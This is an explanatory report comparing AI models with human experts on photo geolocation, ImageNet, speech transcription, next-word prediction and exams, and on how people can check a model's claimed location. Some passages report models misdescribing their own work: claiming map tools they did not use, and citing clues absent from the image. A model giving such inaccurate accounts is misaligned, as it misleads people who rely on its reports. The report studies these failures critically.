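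In September, Anthropic tested its models and some competitors' models on 6,000 Flickr photographs with precise location tags. The photographs were spread across the continents, and Anthropic had removed those that nobody could place, such as extreme close-ups. Each model saw one photograph at a time, without tools or location data. Anthropic had no human results for these photographs, so it used as a baseline the errors of the ranked players who had faced PIGEON. Their median errors were 151 km in the Champion Division, 174 km in the Master Division just below it and 1,714 km in the Gold Division. Anthropic concluded that the best models were "approaching superhuman capabilities".

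In November, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, published *GeoGuesser Bench*, a test that includes 42 rounds from the grand finals of the 2023 and 2024 GeoGuessr World Cups. They ran 23 models on these rounds. The human baseline for each round is the better of the two finalists' guesses.

| Test | Images | People | People's result | Models' results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
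| Mukherjee and colleagues | 1,200 city locations in Street View | Six non-experts | Median error 996 km | Median errors from 5 km (Gemini 3 Flash) to 688 km (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Anthropic | 6,000 Flickr photographs | Champion Division players, on other images | Median error 151 km | Median errors of 37 km (Mythos Preview) and 47 km (Mythos 5) |
| Mao and colleagues | 42 championship rounds in Street View | Better of two finalists in each round | Mean score 4,770 | Mean score 4,352 for the best of 23 models (Claude Opus 4.8) |

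At face value, Anthropic's best models are well ahead of top players, while the best model in the Berkeley test is well behind them. Several differences between the tests help explain the conflicting results.

### Why the results differ

The Berkeley test included none of the models that Anthropic names. The choice of model can matter a lot. In Anthropic's own results, its Opus 5 had a median error of 181 km on the same photographs, about five times that of Mythos Preview and roughly level with the Master Division.

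Flickr photographs and Street View images are hard to locate in different ways. Haas and colleagues also built a version of PIGEON for ordinary photographs. On one set of Flickr images, it placed 10.5% of its guesses within 1 km but had a median error of 333 km. The original PIGEON placed only 5.4% of its Street View guesses within 1 km, yet its median error was 44 km. Flickr seems to have more pictures of recognisable landmarks and also more pictures with hardly any clues, such as one of a water bottle. The comparison is rough because the original PIGEON had four images for each guess and the other version had one. Anthropic also removed many of the pictures that were hopeless to locate.

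Some of the players' knowledge is about Street View itself. Patterson told Willison, for example, that badly joined images leave large rifts in the sky in Senegal, Montenegro and Albania. This knowledge is useless for a holiday photograph. Top players might do worse than 151 km on Anthropic's photographs, or they might do better because so many tourists photograph famous places. Without a human score on the same photographs, Anthropic's result cannot show that its models are superhuman at this test.

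The models might also have seen some of the Flickr photographs during training, along with their locations. Anthropic ran another test on photographs from after the training data ended and got a similar spread of results, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the low errors.

One guess on the wrong continent can lose nearly 5,000 points, which lowers the mean score but has little effect on the median. In the championship rounds, Claude Opus 4.8 had a median score of 4,923, which corresponds to an error of about 23 km, and a mean of 4,352, which corresponds to 207 km. Its typical guess was very good, but a few bad rounds pulled down the average. Mao and colleagues do not give a median for the finalists, so it is unclear who would lead on that measure.

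The GeoAgent results show how sharply a median can change. Gemini 3 Flash had a median error of 5 km but a mean error of 1,099 km. When it had four still images and could not move, its median error was 118 km. All the locations are close to a city centre, so naming the right city puts a guess within a few kilometres. The model named the right city 39.5% of the time with the still images and 50.1% of the time in the first test, where the median was much lower because just over half the guesses had the right city.

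Anthropic compared its models with a borrowed human baseline. The players in that baseline could look around and move, while the models saw a single frame. This gave the people an advantage, so it cannot explain why the models did better.

The Berkeley test also let models move, but many did better when movement was turned off. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4,646 without movement, only 124 points below the finalists. Most models used up steps on moving that they needed for answering. Mukherjee and colleagues found that exploring mainly improves guesses that are already roughly right. In rounds where a model eventually named the right city, its first guess was typically 847 km off, compared with 2,341 km in rounds where it did not.

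The finalists had one minute per round and placed their guesses on an interactive map. The models had up to 40 steps and no such time limit, but they had to give coordinates without a map. A model that recognises a town but gets its latitude wrong loses points, while players never have to recall coordinates.

A baseline that takes the better of the two finalists' guesses in each round excludes most of their bad guesses. Suppose that each player scores 4,900 points in 90% of rounds and 2,000 in the other 10%, and that their bad rounds are independent. Each player averages 4,610. Both do badly in only 1% of rounds, so the better guess averages 4,871. In this hypothetical example, the method adds 261 points, which is more than half of the actual gap between the finalists and Claude Opus 4.8. The real effect could be larger or smaller, because Mao and colleagues do not report the finalists' individual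 averages.

Across all 23 models, 45.7% of attempts at the championship rounds scored zero, mostly because the model ran out of steps or returned an "I don't know" response. Even a random guess would have scored some points. Claude Fable 5 gave no valid answer in 18 of the 42 rounds and averaged 2,821 points across all 42. In the 24 rounds it answered, it averaged 4,937, above the finalists' 4,770, but this comparison overstates the model's ability if those rounds tended to be easier.

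Gemini 3 Flash's results on the two Street View tests show the effect of scoring unanswered rounds as zero. It had the lowest median error in GeoAgent, which uses a model's current best guess when its actions run out. In the Berkeley test, it gave no answer in 17 championship rounds and averaged 2,851 points overall, compared with 4,790 in the rounds it answered.

But missing answers explain only part of the best model's deficit. Claude Opus 4.8 failed to answer two rounds, and excluding them raises its average to 4,570, still 200 points below the finalists.

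### Which people the models beat

The best models clearly beat people with little or moderate experience of the game. In GeoAgent, all six models had a lower median error than the volunteers when they could explore. GPT-5 Mini named the right country 81.2% of the time, compared with 36.6% for the volunteers.

The best non-expert volunteer had a mean error of 1,720 km, which was better than Claude Haiku 4.5 (2,181 km) and slightly better than Llama 4 Scout (1,779 km), but far worse than GPT-5 Mini (900 km) and Gemini 3 Flash. The volunteers did not all see the same locations, so small differences mean little. The models' accuracy varies by region. GPT-5 Mini's mean error was 572 km in Western Europe and 3,961 km in Northern Africa, so a person who knows a region well may still do better there.

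PIGEON, a specialised model, has also beaten highly ranked GeoGuessr players in timed Street View games over hundreds of matches. There is less evidence comparing general vision-language models with such players, mainly Patterson's 20 or so rounds and Anthropic's comparison across different photographs. Both suggest that the best general models are at least close to the level of these players, but neither is a large contest in which models and players saw the same images.

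It is not yet clear whether any model beats the very best players. PIGEON's six wins against a professional are evidence that it was better than that player, but the championship rounds favour the finalists. To settle the question, researchers would need to test finalists and models on the same new images and views, require an answer every time and report each finalist's score separately.

The question is also open for people who locate photographs as part of an investigation. They can spend hours on a single image, comparing it with satellite pictures and searching the web, which none of these contests allowed human players to do. Investigators at Bellingcat, a group that verifies images from conflicts and other events, tested Anthropic's claim in October 2026. Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, reported big improvements in the models but concluded that humans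 "remain key".

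## Checking a claimed location

Finding out where a photograph was taken can be hard even when confirming the right answer is easy. Someone looking for the place may have to consider all of the Earth's land, about 149 million square kilometres. A model that gives coordinates within a kilometre of the true place reduces this to about three square kilometres, which a person can look over on a satellite map. They only need to see whether the buildings and roads in the photograph are also on the map, which doesn't require knowing, for example, which countries use a certain kind of lamp post.

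Someone who would lose badly to a model at GeoGuessr can still catch some of its mistakes by checking the claimed location on a map, which contains information that the photograph does not. The people who labelled the German traffic signs had a similar advantage because they could see the full video frames.

### The investigator's check

*明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), an article by fact-checkers at the Chinese news outlet The Paper, describes the basic method, which is to compare the landmarks, roads and landforms in a picture with satellite maps to establish the camera's coordinates. If a model gives coordinates for a photograph of a petrol station on a bend with a water tower behind it, a checker can look for the bend, the station and the tower on a satellite map of that location.

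The investigator first notes the fixed features in the photograph: the station's canopy, the tower, the bend in the road, and the outline of the hills. They also note the order of these features from left to right. They then open satellite imagery at the coordinates and look for the same arrangement from above. The canopy should appear as a rectangle beside a curve in the road, and the tower as a circle with a long shadow.

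If both are there, the investigator works out where the camera stood. When one object is directly in front of another in the photograph, the camera must have been on the line through both. A second pair of objects gives a second line, and the camera stood where the two lines cross. The investigator can then view the scene from that point in Street View or Google Earth and compare smaller details, such as the spacing of the poles. In *OSINT Field Notes #14* (2026), the investigator Benjamin Strick uses Google Earth to place two videos filmed from opposite sides of a university gate in Khartoum.

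Finally, the investigator looks for details that don't fit, and for other places that would fit equally well. Many petrol stations stand on a bend near a water tower, so those features alone prove little. Each further detail that matches in the right position rules out more alternatives. A clear mismatch can rule out the location, unless there is an explanation for it, such as recent building work.

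The same comparison can expose a false claim. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Frederick Cook claimed to have made the first ascent of Alaska's Denali in 1906 and offered as proof a photograph he said showed the summit. The photograph turned out to show a different mountain.

Confirming the place does not establish when someone took a picture or what happened there. Strick gives the example of two videos of a shooting, one showing a person with a gun and the other a person on the ground. Strick uses the corner of a building to put both views on one sketch, but a different shooter could have stood nearby without appearing in either video.

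Shadows can help check a photograph's claimed time. *GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a 2018 method that works out the sun's position from a single shadow and compares it with where the sun should have been at the claimed time and place. The method flagged 91.5% of falsified photographs.

### When the check fails

The check needs something to compare the photograph with. Many roads have no street-level imagery, and a satellite picture shows roofs but few walls or signs. The imagery may also be out of date or tampered with. In *OSINT Field Notes #13* (2026), Strick describes a Russian military site that was hidden on Yandex Maps under copied patches of forest. Images from other providers showed the buildings underneath.

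Some photographs show too little detail to match to a place. The hardest picture in The Paper's test, according to its fact-checkers, showed a road near Lake Turkana in Kenya with hardly any geographical clues. Bellingcat's *Online Masterclass in Visual Intelligence*, a course for investigators, lists blurred images, remote villages and short videos without landmarks among the cases where most investigations stop. A model may still guess such a place correctly, but a person may have no way to confirm the guess.

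The guess can also be near the right place but not close enough. A circle with a radius of 25 km covers nearly 2,000 square kilometres, more than 600 times the area of one with a radius of 1 km. If nothing matches at the coordinates, the investigator has to search the surroundings and may not know when to stop. Failing to find a match there does not show that the model picked the wrong region.

A readable name can also mislead. Strick photographed a coffee window in Kyiv with the café's name on the sign. A Google Maps search for the name led to another branch, while ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all gave the correct street. An investigator who relied only on that search might have rejected three correct answers.

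A model can do the check instead of a person, but the results so far are poor when it has only the photograph. Zhang and Wang gave five vision-language models photographs from 30 cities and asked whether each came from within 150 metres of a claimed place. A delivery company might ask the same question about a driver's photograph of a drop-off. They measured how well the models told true claims from false ones with a statistic called *d*′:

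*d*′ = *z*(share of true claims accepted) − *z*(share of false claims accepted)

Here *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that guesses scores 0. A model that accepts 69% of true claims and 31% of false ones scores about 1, and none of the five models scored that high. When the models wrongly accepted a claim, they reported at least 80% confidence in 83.8% of cases. The models had to judge from the scene itself, so the results are weak evidence of how well a model that can open a map would do.

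Zhang and Wang also found that what a user tells a model beforehand affects its answer. They added a sentence such as "I took this photo near X", where X was a real place between 0.5 and 6 km from the true location. When the picture had few legible clues, the model mostly repeated the hint, so its typical answer was as far off as the hint was. If an investigator mentions a suspected location and the model gives the same one back, the match is therefore very little evidence that the location is correct.

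### How often models get close enough

The usefulness of the investigator's check depends on how often models guess within about a kilometre of the true location. The GeoGuessr score hardly measures this, because it barely changes once a guess is close.

For their October 2026 test, Postma and Ramalho therefore added a logarithmic score from 0 to 100 that counts every tenfold reduction in distance equally. They used 52 photographs that had never appeared online, so no model could have seen them in training or found them with a search. Bellingcat had run similar tests since June 2025, but this time it used harder photographs and asked for a single set of coordinates.

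Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Several models placed at least 10 of the 52 photographs within 1 km, and the top models placed more than half within 25 km. For many photographs, even a good model only narrows an investigator's search to a district or region. A few attempts produced no location. One version of GeoSeer, a commercial geolocation service, rejected four photographs as unsuitable.

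Postma and Ramalho argue that people remain necessary because no model came close to finding the exact spot every time. In military targeting, the subject of Anthropic's own test, a wrong location can get people killed. Bellingcat's reputation also depends on getting such details right. This argument holds even if people are no better than models at finding places, because someone still has to confirm the exact spot before anyone relies on it. Eliot Higgins, Bellingcat's founder, made a similar point in a remark that Willison quoted in April 2025. He compared the models to an electric whisk, which speeds up the work but still leaves the cook to check whether the peaks are stiff.

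The Paper ran a smaller test in November 2026. Its fact-checkers took ten photographs from colleagues' phones, each from a different country, removed the stored coordinates and gave them to six models and tools. The median error was 0.39 km for ChatGPT and 0.63 km for Geo-Sleuth, an open-source tool running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Each placed six photographs within 1 km of the correct location and seven within 25 km. Gemini and DeepSeek each placed five within 25 km, but their median errors were 259 km and 420 km.

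These medians exaggerate the difference. With ten photographs, the median lies halfway between the fifth- and sixth-smallest errors, so one more good guess could have reduced Gemini's or DeepSeek's median to a few kilometres. GeoSeer and the Chinese chatbot Doubao had the highest total GeoGuessr scores because they were more consistent than ChatGPT, though less precise on most photographs. The Paper ran each photograph only once and warns that the results may be partly due to chance.

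The fact-checkers had also ranked the photographs by how hard they seemed. They considered a photograph of a street beside the Hall of Justice in Los Angeles the easiest, since it showed a landmark and a clear bus-stop sign. It ranked only seventh by the tools' combined score, mainly because Gemini placed it in Japan. All six tools placed a Spanish photograph of medium difficulty within a kilometre of its true location. Gemini's error was large, but a person could catch it quickly.

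Some models gave unreliable accounts of how they had found a place. They mentioned map tools that they did not necessarily have full access to. ChatGPT later wrote that it had not really used Google Earth to match the terrain in 3D, but that statement is not strong evidence either, because it comes from the same model. A record of the tools the software actually ran would be more reliable.

A real source can also be weak evidence. In a seaside photograph from Chile, ChatGPT noticed a pier, then found a government decree that mentions a pier, a promenade and a boathouse at Bahía Porvenir. A reader can look up the decree, but it only shows that the town has facilities of that kind. The Paper warns that once a model has settled on the wrong place, searching can easily turn up more material that supports it.

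### Testing the stated reasons

Vision-language models can support their guesses with a reasoning chain, which lists visible clues and what each suggests about the location. A good chain shows a checker what to look for. Talreja and colleagues built GeoRC to compare models' chains with those of three GeoGuessr players: Radu Casapu, the 2025 world champion, and Joshua Diao and Tejas Santanam, who both rank in the top 0.01%.

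The three players wrote chains for 500 Street View scenes. All three covered the same 150 scenes and split the other 350, for a total of 800 chains. Their instructions were to describe each clue and say where it occurs. For example, "short bollards with a black cap, found in Austria and the former Yugoslavia" is better than "an Austrian bollard", because a reader can compare the description with the picture.

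Georgia Tech (2026) reported how Casapu narrowed down the location of one picture. A white house with a red hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal, and trees that looked like eucalyptus suggested northern Portugal or Galicia, in north-western Spain. The signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal, so the answer was Galicia.

To score a model's chain, another language model compares each of its points with the expert's whole chain and rates the match from 0 to 100. The average is the chain's precision. It then compares each of the expert's points with the model's whole chain, and that average is the recall. The two combine into a single score:

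F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model lists three clues, which score 100, 50 and 0 against the expert's clues. Its precision is the average, 50. If the expert's five clues average 30 when scored against the model's, recall is 30 and F1 is 37.5. A long list of clues tends to raise recall, but it lowers precision if most of them do not match. The table gives average scores for the experts, some of the models and two baselines.

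| Source of the chain | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, compared with one another | 55.1 | 65.4 | 56.7 | 90.0% to 97.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 | 43.7 | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 44.1 | 43.4 | 91.2% |
| GPT-5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 42.3 | 88.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.2 | 38.2 | 40.2 | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 24.0 | 48.3 | 29.1 | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.8 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 64.4% |
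| Model told the place but not shown the photograph | 27.9 | 20.1 | 18.1 | – |
| Expert's chain for a different place | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 | – |

The best model is 13 points behind the experts on F1. More worryingly, a language model scored 18 without seeing the photograph. Talreja and colleagues told it the country and city, and it listed features typical of the place, some of which the expert had also mentioned. Qwen3-VL-8B, which was given the photograph, scored only four points more.

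The best expert named the right country 97.3% of the time, compared with 91.2% for the best model. The third expert, at 90.0%, was slightly below two of the models. The experts' percentages appear to cover only the 150 shared scenes, while the models' cover all 500. The experts also sometimes used a compass, which the models did not have.

A model with higher-scoring reasoning chains does not necessarily give better answers. GPT-4.1 had the highest F1 of any model but named the right country less often than the other proprietary models.

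### Invented clues

Talreja and colleagues found several kinds of error in the low-scoring chains. Sometimes the model tied a real clue to one country when several have it. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a white roadside post with an orange reflector as German, but the scene was in Czechia. Other clues were accurate but didn't help locate the scene, such as a blue sky with white clouds. Models also cited searches in Google Maps or Google Earth, although they had no tools in this test.

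The most serious problem for a checker is that a model may cite clues that are not in the picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro described a factory in the distance as a particular sugar plant in Nag Hammadi, Egypt, when the photograph showed India. GPT-5 placed a Swiss scene in France and cited a blue sign with the French word for "private", which was not there.

A correct answer can also come with invented evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly placed another scene in Ukraine, but its explanation cited part of a nearby city's name in Cyrillic letters on a blurry bus stop. The researchers marked the lettering as invented.

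James Hays, a co-author of the study who also developed im2gps, asked why invented clues so often agree with the right answer. He believes the models first recognise the place from many features at once, then look for supporting evidence, some of it invented. The chains fit this explanation, since they tend to begin with the conclusion and then list reasons. They do not prove it, because the text of a chain does not show what happened inside the model. People can also recognise a place first and find reasons afterwards. The experts were instructed to record their actual thinking, but the study included no way to confirm that they did.

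The models also missed small details that the experts used, such as the yellow and black stripes at the ends of a bridge in Panama or distant snow poles in Norway. One likely reason is that models often process a smaller version of the image. When the researchers gave Gemma 3 a large image of one scene, it cited a US stop sign and guessed Vermont. When they shrank the same image to 256 by 256 pixels, it cited a red bollard and guessed the Cotswolds, in England.

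Anyone with the photograph can check whether a clue is there, although they may need to zoom in. Checking whether the clue points to the claimed country takes more knowledge, since the person has to know that Czechia also has such posts. Neither check shows whether the clue influenced the model's answer. A checker who finds no Cyrillic letters on the bus stop has reason to ignore that clue, but not to conclude that the photograph isn't from Ukraine.

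GeoRC's scores measure agreement with an expert, not sound reasoning. One player may rely on soil and another on electricity poles, and both may be right, which is why the experts scored only 57 against one another. A model gets no credit for a true and useful clue that the expert left out, but it can get credit for an invented clue if the expert mentioned something similar.

The automated judge is imperfect too. Its scores for individual chains differed from the experts' by about 12 points on average, although the differences largely cancelled out over many chains. The researchers also tried giving the judge the photograph to help catch invented clues, but its scores then matched the experts' less closely.

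Newer models may write better reasoning chains. Google and OpenAI have since released successors to the models tested, and Talreja and colleagues could not run the largest open-weight models. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes GeoSkill, a system that draws on a library of written geolocation skills. GeoSkill reached a recall of 63.2 on GeoRC, close to the experts' 65.4. Recall alone is weak evidence of good reasoning, though. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a higher recall than any of the proprietary models, mostly because it listed many unhelpful clues.

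### Which objects affect the answer

Researchers can also test which parts of an image a model relies on without asking the model for an explanation. In *Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models*, Durrieu, Muller and colleagues (2026) did this with a convolutional network they had trained to distinguish street scenes in France, India and Japan. The network was right 87% of the time.

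The researchers first computed an attribution map, which marks the pixels that most influenced the network's choice of country. Such maps often highlight broad, vague areas, so they used a second model to divide the image into separate objects. They kept the objects that overlapped most with the influential pixels and drew a box around each. Many of the boxes contained vehicles, walls, street signs or road markings.

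Then they tested whether these objects mattered. In the deletion test, they covered the boxes and measured how much the network's accuracy fell. In the insertion test, they hid everything except the boxes and measured how much accuracy remained. They compared both results with those for randomly placed boxes of similar size. Covering the selected objects reduced accuracy more than covering random areas did, and showing only those objects preserved more accuracy than showing only random areas.

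Attribution maps are better evidence of what influenced the network than a written chain of reasoning, but they are less informative. A box around a car does not show whether the network responded to the number plate, the model of car or the side of the road it was on. Some boxes contained only part of an object or no recognisable object. The network chose between just three countries. Computing attribution maps also usually requires access to a model's internal calculations, which companies such as OpenAI and Google do not give the public.

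A user of a closed model can still try a rough version of the deletion test by covering a sign in the photo and asking again. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need the sign, even if it called the sign decisive. If the answer changes, the sign probably mattered, although covering it may have confused the model.

An investigator can check the coordinates without relying on the model's explanation. If the buildings, roads and skyline match the map, the match confirms the location even if every reason in the explanation was made up. Another person can also repeat the comparison, but there is still no comparably simple way to confirm why a model produced a particular location.

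## Objects, speech, next words and examinations

Models have outscored people on many tasks besides naming traffic signs and locating photographs. These include specialised tasks, such as comparing faces or reading mammograms, and things most people do every day, such as recognising objects, following speech and guessing how a sentence will continue. Models have also outscored people on written examinations, including one designed to challenge scientists with doctorates.

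### Naming objects

The ImageNet contest uses photographs from 1,000 categories, from goldfish to letter openers. A network makes five guesses for each photograph and gets credit if any matches the label. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, reported that their network had an error rate of 4.94% on the 100,000 test photographs, slightly below the 5.1% reported for people. As far as they knew, this was the first published case of a model beating people at this task.

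The 5.1% human baseline in the 2015 claim came from one person, the more accurate and more practised of two annotators. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), this annotator practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute, picking five categories for each image from the full list, which showed 13 example photographs per category. The second annotator practised on only 100 images, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong.

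On 1,500 images, an error rate of 5.1% is about 76 errors, and a rate of 4.94% would be about 74. A difference of two images is far too small to show whether the model or the annotator is better. Allowing for chance, the annotator's true error rate could be anywhere between about 4% and 6%. Kaiming He and colleagues also cautioned that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general, and that machines still made mistakes on everyday objects that people would recognize easily.

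Russakovsky and colleagues examined the errors of the annotator and of GoogLeNet, the best network of 2014. More than a third of the annotator's errors involved fine distinctions, such as between the more than 120 dog breeds on the list. In about a quarter, the annotator had not realised that the right category was on the list. GoogLeNet had more trouble with small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem or a quill in someone's hand, and with photographs whose colours had been altered by a filter. It got about 102 of the 1,500 images wrong, and the annotator got about 72 of those 102 right.

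Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, ran a much more thorough comparison. Many photographs show several things on the list, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mug, so the researchers first checked whether each answer that 72 models had given for about 40,000 images was correct. One guess per image was then enough, and any correct answer counted. Five people trained for the test with example photographs, a labelling guide they wrote themselves and help from a judge of dog competitions. Each then labelled 2,000 images, which typically took 36 hours.

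Half of those images came from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set that other researchers collected by closely following the original method. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Objects only, ImageNet | Objects only, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least accurate person overall | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Most accurate person on ImageNet | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |
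| Best model | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |

On the original images, the best model was more accurate than two of the five people and less accurate than the best person. On the new images, all five people beat it. The people's scores changed by no more than about one percentage point between the two sets, while every model's score fell by 5 to 8 points. The people also did better than the best model on inanimate objects, and made most of their mistakes on animals. All five misread the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models misread the same 27 images, mostly of objects such as a cup or a nail. Only two images were in both groups.

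These five people wrote the study, had a strong reason to do well, and helped decide which answers counted as correct, so they do not represent the public. Three had also seen the test images while reviewing the models' answers, though they then avoided the images for six months. The other two had not seen them, and both still scored higher than the best model. The study shows that trained and motivated people could beat the models of early 2020 and were well ahead of the models of 2015. Models have improved since then.

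### When the answer key is wrong

Russakovsky and colleagues found that about five of the 1,500 labels, or 0.3%, were wrong. That is more than the two-image gap between the annotator and the 2015 network, so correcting the labels could reverse their ranking. Suppose the network had taken the same test and made 74 errors to the annotator's 76. If the annotator had given the true answer on two of the mislabelled images, and the network had given the same wrong answer as the key, correcting those two labels would leave the annotator with 74 errors and the network with 76.

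Each wrong label can change the difference between two scores by up to two answers, so a lead is only safe from labelling errors if it is more than twice the labels' error rate. In this sample, wrong labels lowered the annotator's and GoogLeNet's scores by about the same amount, so they don't appear to have favoured either side, but a lead of two images is small enough that they could still account for it.

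Later estimates of the number of wrong labels are much higher. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller studied ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which researchers often use for testing because the official test labels are not public. A program flagged 5,440 images where a model's predictions suggested the label was wrong. Five online workers then looked at each one. For 2,916 images, or about 6% of the whole set, fewer than three of the five agreed with the original label.

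Experts also checked a sample of images that the program had not flagged and disagreed with 16% of the labels, which raised the estimated error rate for the whole set to nearly 20%. Most of the difference from the 0.3% figure probably comes from different definitions of an error. By the experts' figures, roughly half of the 20% are images with two valid labels, so the original label is incomplete but not false. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) describes another relabelling of the same 50,000 images, which left 3,163 of them with no acceptable label.

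Northcutt and colleagues also tested whether correcting the labels changes how models rank. The ranking of 34 models hardly changed across the whole set, but it nearly reversed on the images with a wrong label and a clear correction. On those images, NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th when the corrected labels were used, and ResNet-18, a much smaller one, rose from last to first. One likely reason is that larger networks are better at learning the labellers' habits, including their mistakes. A set with more wrong labels could therefore lead someone to pick the worse model. ResNet-18 would overtake its larger relative ResNet-50 if clearly mislabelled images made up about 9% of the test, compared with about 3% now.

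Faulty answer keys can also make good models look worse than they are. For *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), experts reviewed the mistakes that top models still made on ImageNet. Nearly half were valid alternative answers, according to the summary in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), but about 40% were errors a person could readily see. A person can usually check these answers by looking at the photograph, though dog breeds are harder because the checker has to know how the breeds differ.

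### Writing down speech

Researchers score transcripts by their word error rate:

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Here *S* is the number of words the transcriber replaced with other words, *D* the number left out, *I* the number added, and *N* the number of words in the reference transcript. If the reference has 100 words and a transcript replaces three and leaves out two, its word error rate is 5%. People made the reference by listening carefully to the recording.

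In 2016 Wayne Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that their system had matched professional transcribers. They tested it on recorded telephone calls from Switchboard, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. To measure human performance, Microsoft added the recordings to the normal workload of a transcription service without saying that they were a test. One person wrote each transcript and another corrected it.

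A few months later, George Saon and colleagues at IBM published a tougher human baseline in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*. Three people transcribed the same recordings, a fourth checked their work, and IBM reported the best of the three results.

| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Professionals in Microsoft's test | 5.9% | 11.3% |
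| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Best of three professionals in IBM's test | 5.1% | 6.8% |

Microsoft's system matched ordinary professional transcribers, but IBM's best transcriber was more accurate than either company's system. Later in 2017 Microsoft reached an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, which matched that transcriber. On the family calls, the transcriber's lead of more than three points was much harder to close. Whether a system matches "professional transcribers" therefore depends on how carefully those professionals worked.

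People and machines made similar mistakes. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, a 2017 paper by Andreas Stolcke and Jasha Droppo of Microsoft, found that both mostly had trouble with the same short, common words. The main exception was that the system confused "uh", which shows that a speaker is hesitating, with "uh-huh", which shows that a listener is following. People rarely mix these up because they have opposite functions in a conversation. When the researchers showed people pairs of faulty transcripts and asked which one came from the machine, they guessed hardly better than chance.

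The claims have held up less well on other recordings. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Americans. The average word error rate was 19% for white speakers and 35% for Black speakers, compared with about 5% on Switchboard for systems from some of the same companies.

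Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI reported a similar problem in 2022, in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, which introduced the Whisper model. On LibriSpeech, a set of recordings of people reading books aloud, the best systems had reached a word error rate of 1.4%, well below a human baseline of 5.8%. But a system's score on LibriSpeech was a poor guide to its score on other tests. An older model and Whisper both scored 2.7% on LibriSpeech, yet on a range of other recordings the older model averaged 29.3% and Whisper 12.8%. Whisper had learned from 680,000 hours of varied audio from the internet. On 25 recordings that professionals also transcribed, Whisper came close to their accuracy but did not beat the best services.

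Whisper also sometimes invented whole phrases or sentences, which a human transcriber would hardly ever do. *Careless Whisper*, a 2024 paper by Koenecke and colleagues, found such inventions in about 1% of its transcripts. They tended to appear where the speaker paused. An invented sentence can read perfectly well, unlike many misheard words, so someone with only the transcript has little chance of noticing it. Anyone can catch it by listening to the recording, but that takes at least as long as the recording lasts, which removes much of the benefit of automatic transcription. Newer systems probably invent fewer sentences, but checking their transcripts still requires listening to the recording.

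### Guessing the next word

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a text. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tested whether models do this better than people. The correct answer is the token that actually comes next in the text, so nobody has to label it.

In the first experiment, about 60 people read passages from web pages and guessed each next token, learning the right answer after every guess. They were right about 30% of the time, compared with 49% on the same text for GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. A model about a thousandth the size of GPT-3 also did better than nearly all of the participants. People who made hundreds of guesses scored about the same as the rest, so a little practice does not seem to help much.

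The other experiment measured how well people judge probabilities. The standard measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the guesser gave to the token that actually came next. Someone who always gives the right token a probability of one in 20 has a perplexity of 20, and lower is better. A model can give a probability for each of tens of thousands of tokens, but no person could write them all down. The researchers therefore showed people two continuations, the real one and one suggested by a small model, and asked how likely each was to be real. From the answers, they estimated the participants' perplexity. The people again did worse than small models. This result is less certain than the first because it depends on people stating odds accurately, which most of them rarely do.

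A wrong guess in this test is often still a sensible one. If a sentence begins "She put the cup on the", both "table" and "counter" are reasonable, but only the author's choice counts as correct. A person can instantly check a guess against the original text, but when a model writes something new, there is no original to compare it with. A superhuman score can also reflect a narrow skill. GPT-3 was much better than people at predicting text, but in 2022 it was still worse than many of them at writing an accurate essay or a working program.

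### Written examinations

Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly review of the field, compares models with people on well-known tests. According to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), models now match or exceed the human baseline on ImageNet, the SuperGLUE language tasks and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to medicine. They have reached or approached it on doctoral-level science questions, questions that combine images and text, and competition mathematics.

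Models were still behind people on some tasks when the report came out in the spring. On OSWorld, which involves operating a computer, the best model completed 66.3% of tasks, compared with 72.35% for people. The best model read pictures of clocks correctly only about half the time, compared with 90% for people, according to Stanford HAI. Models have improved quickly since, so these gaps may have narrowed or closed.

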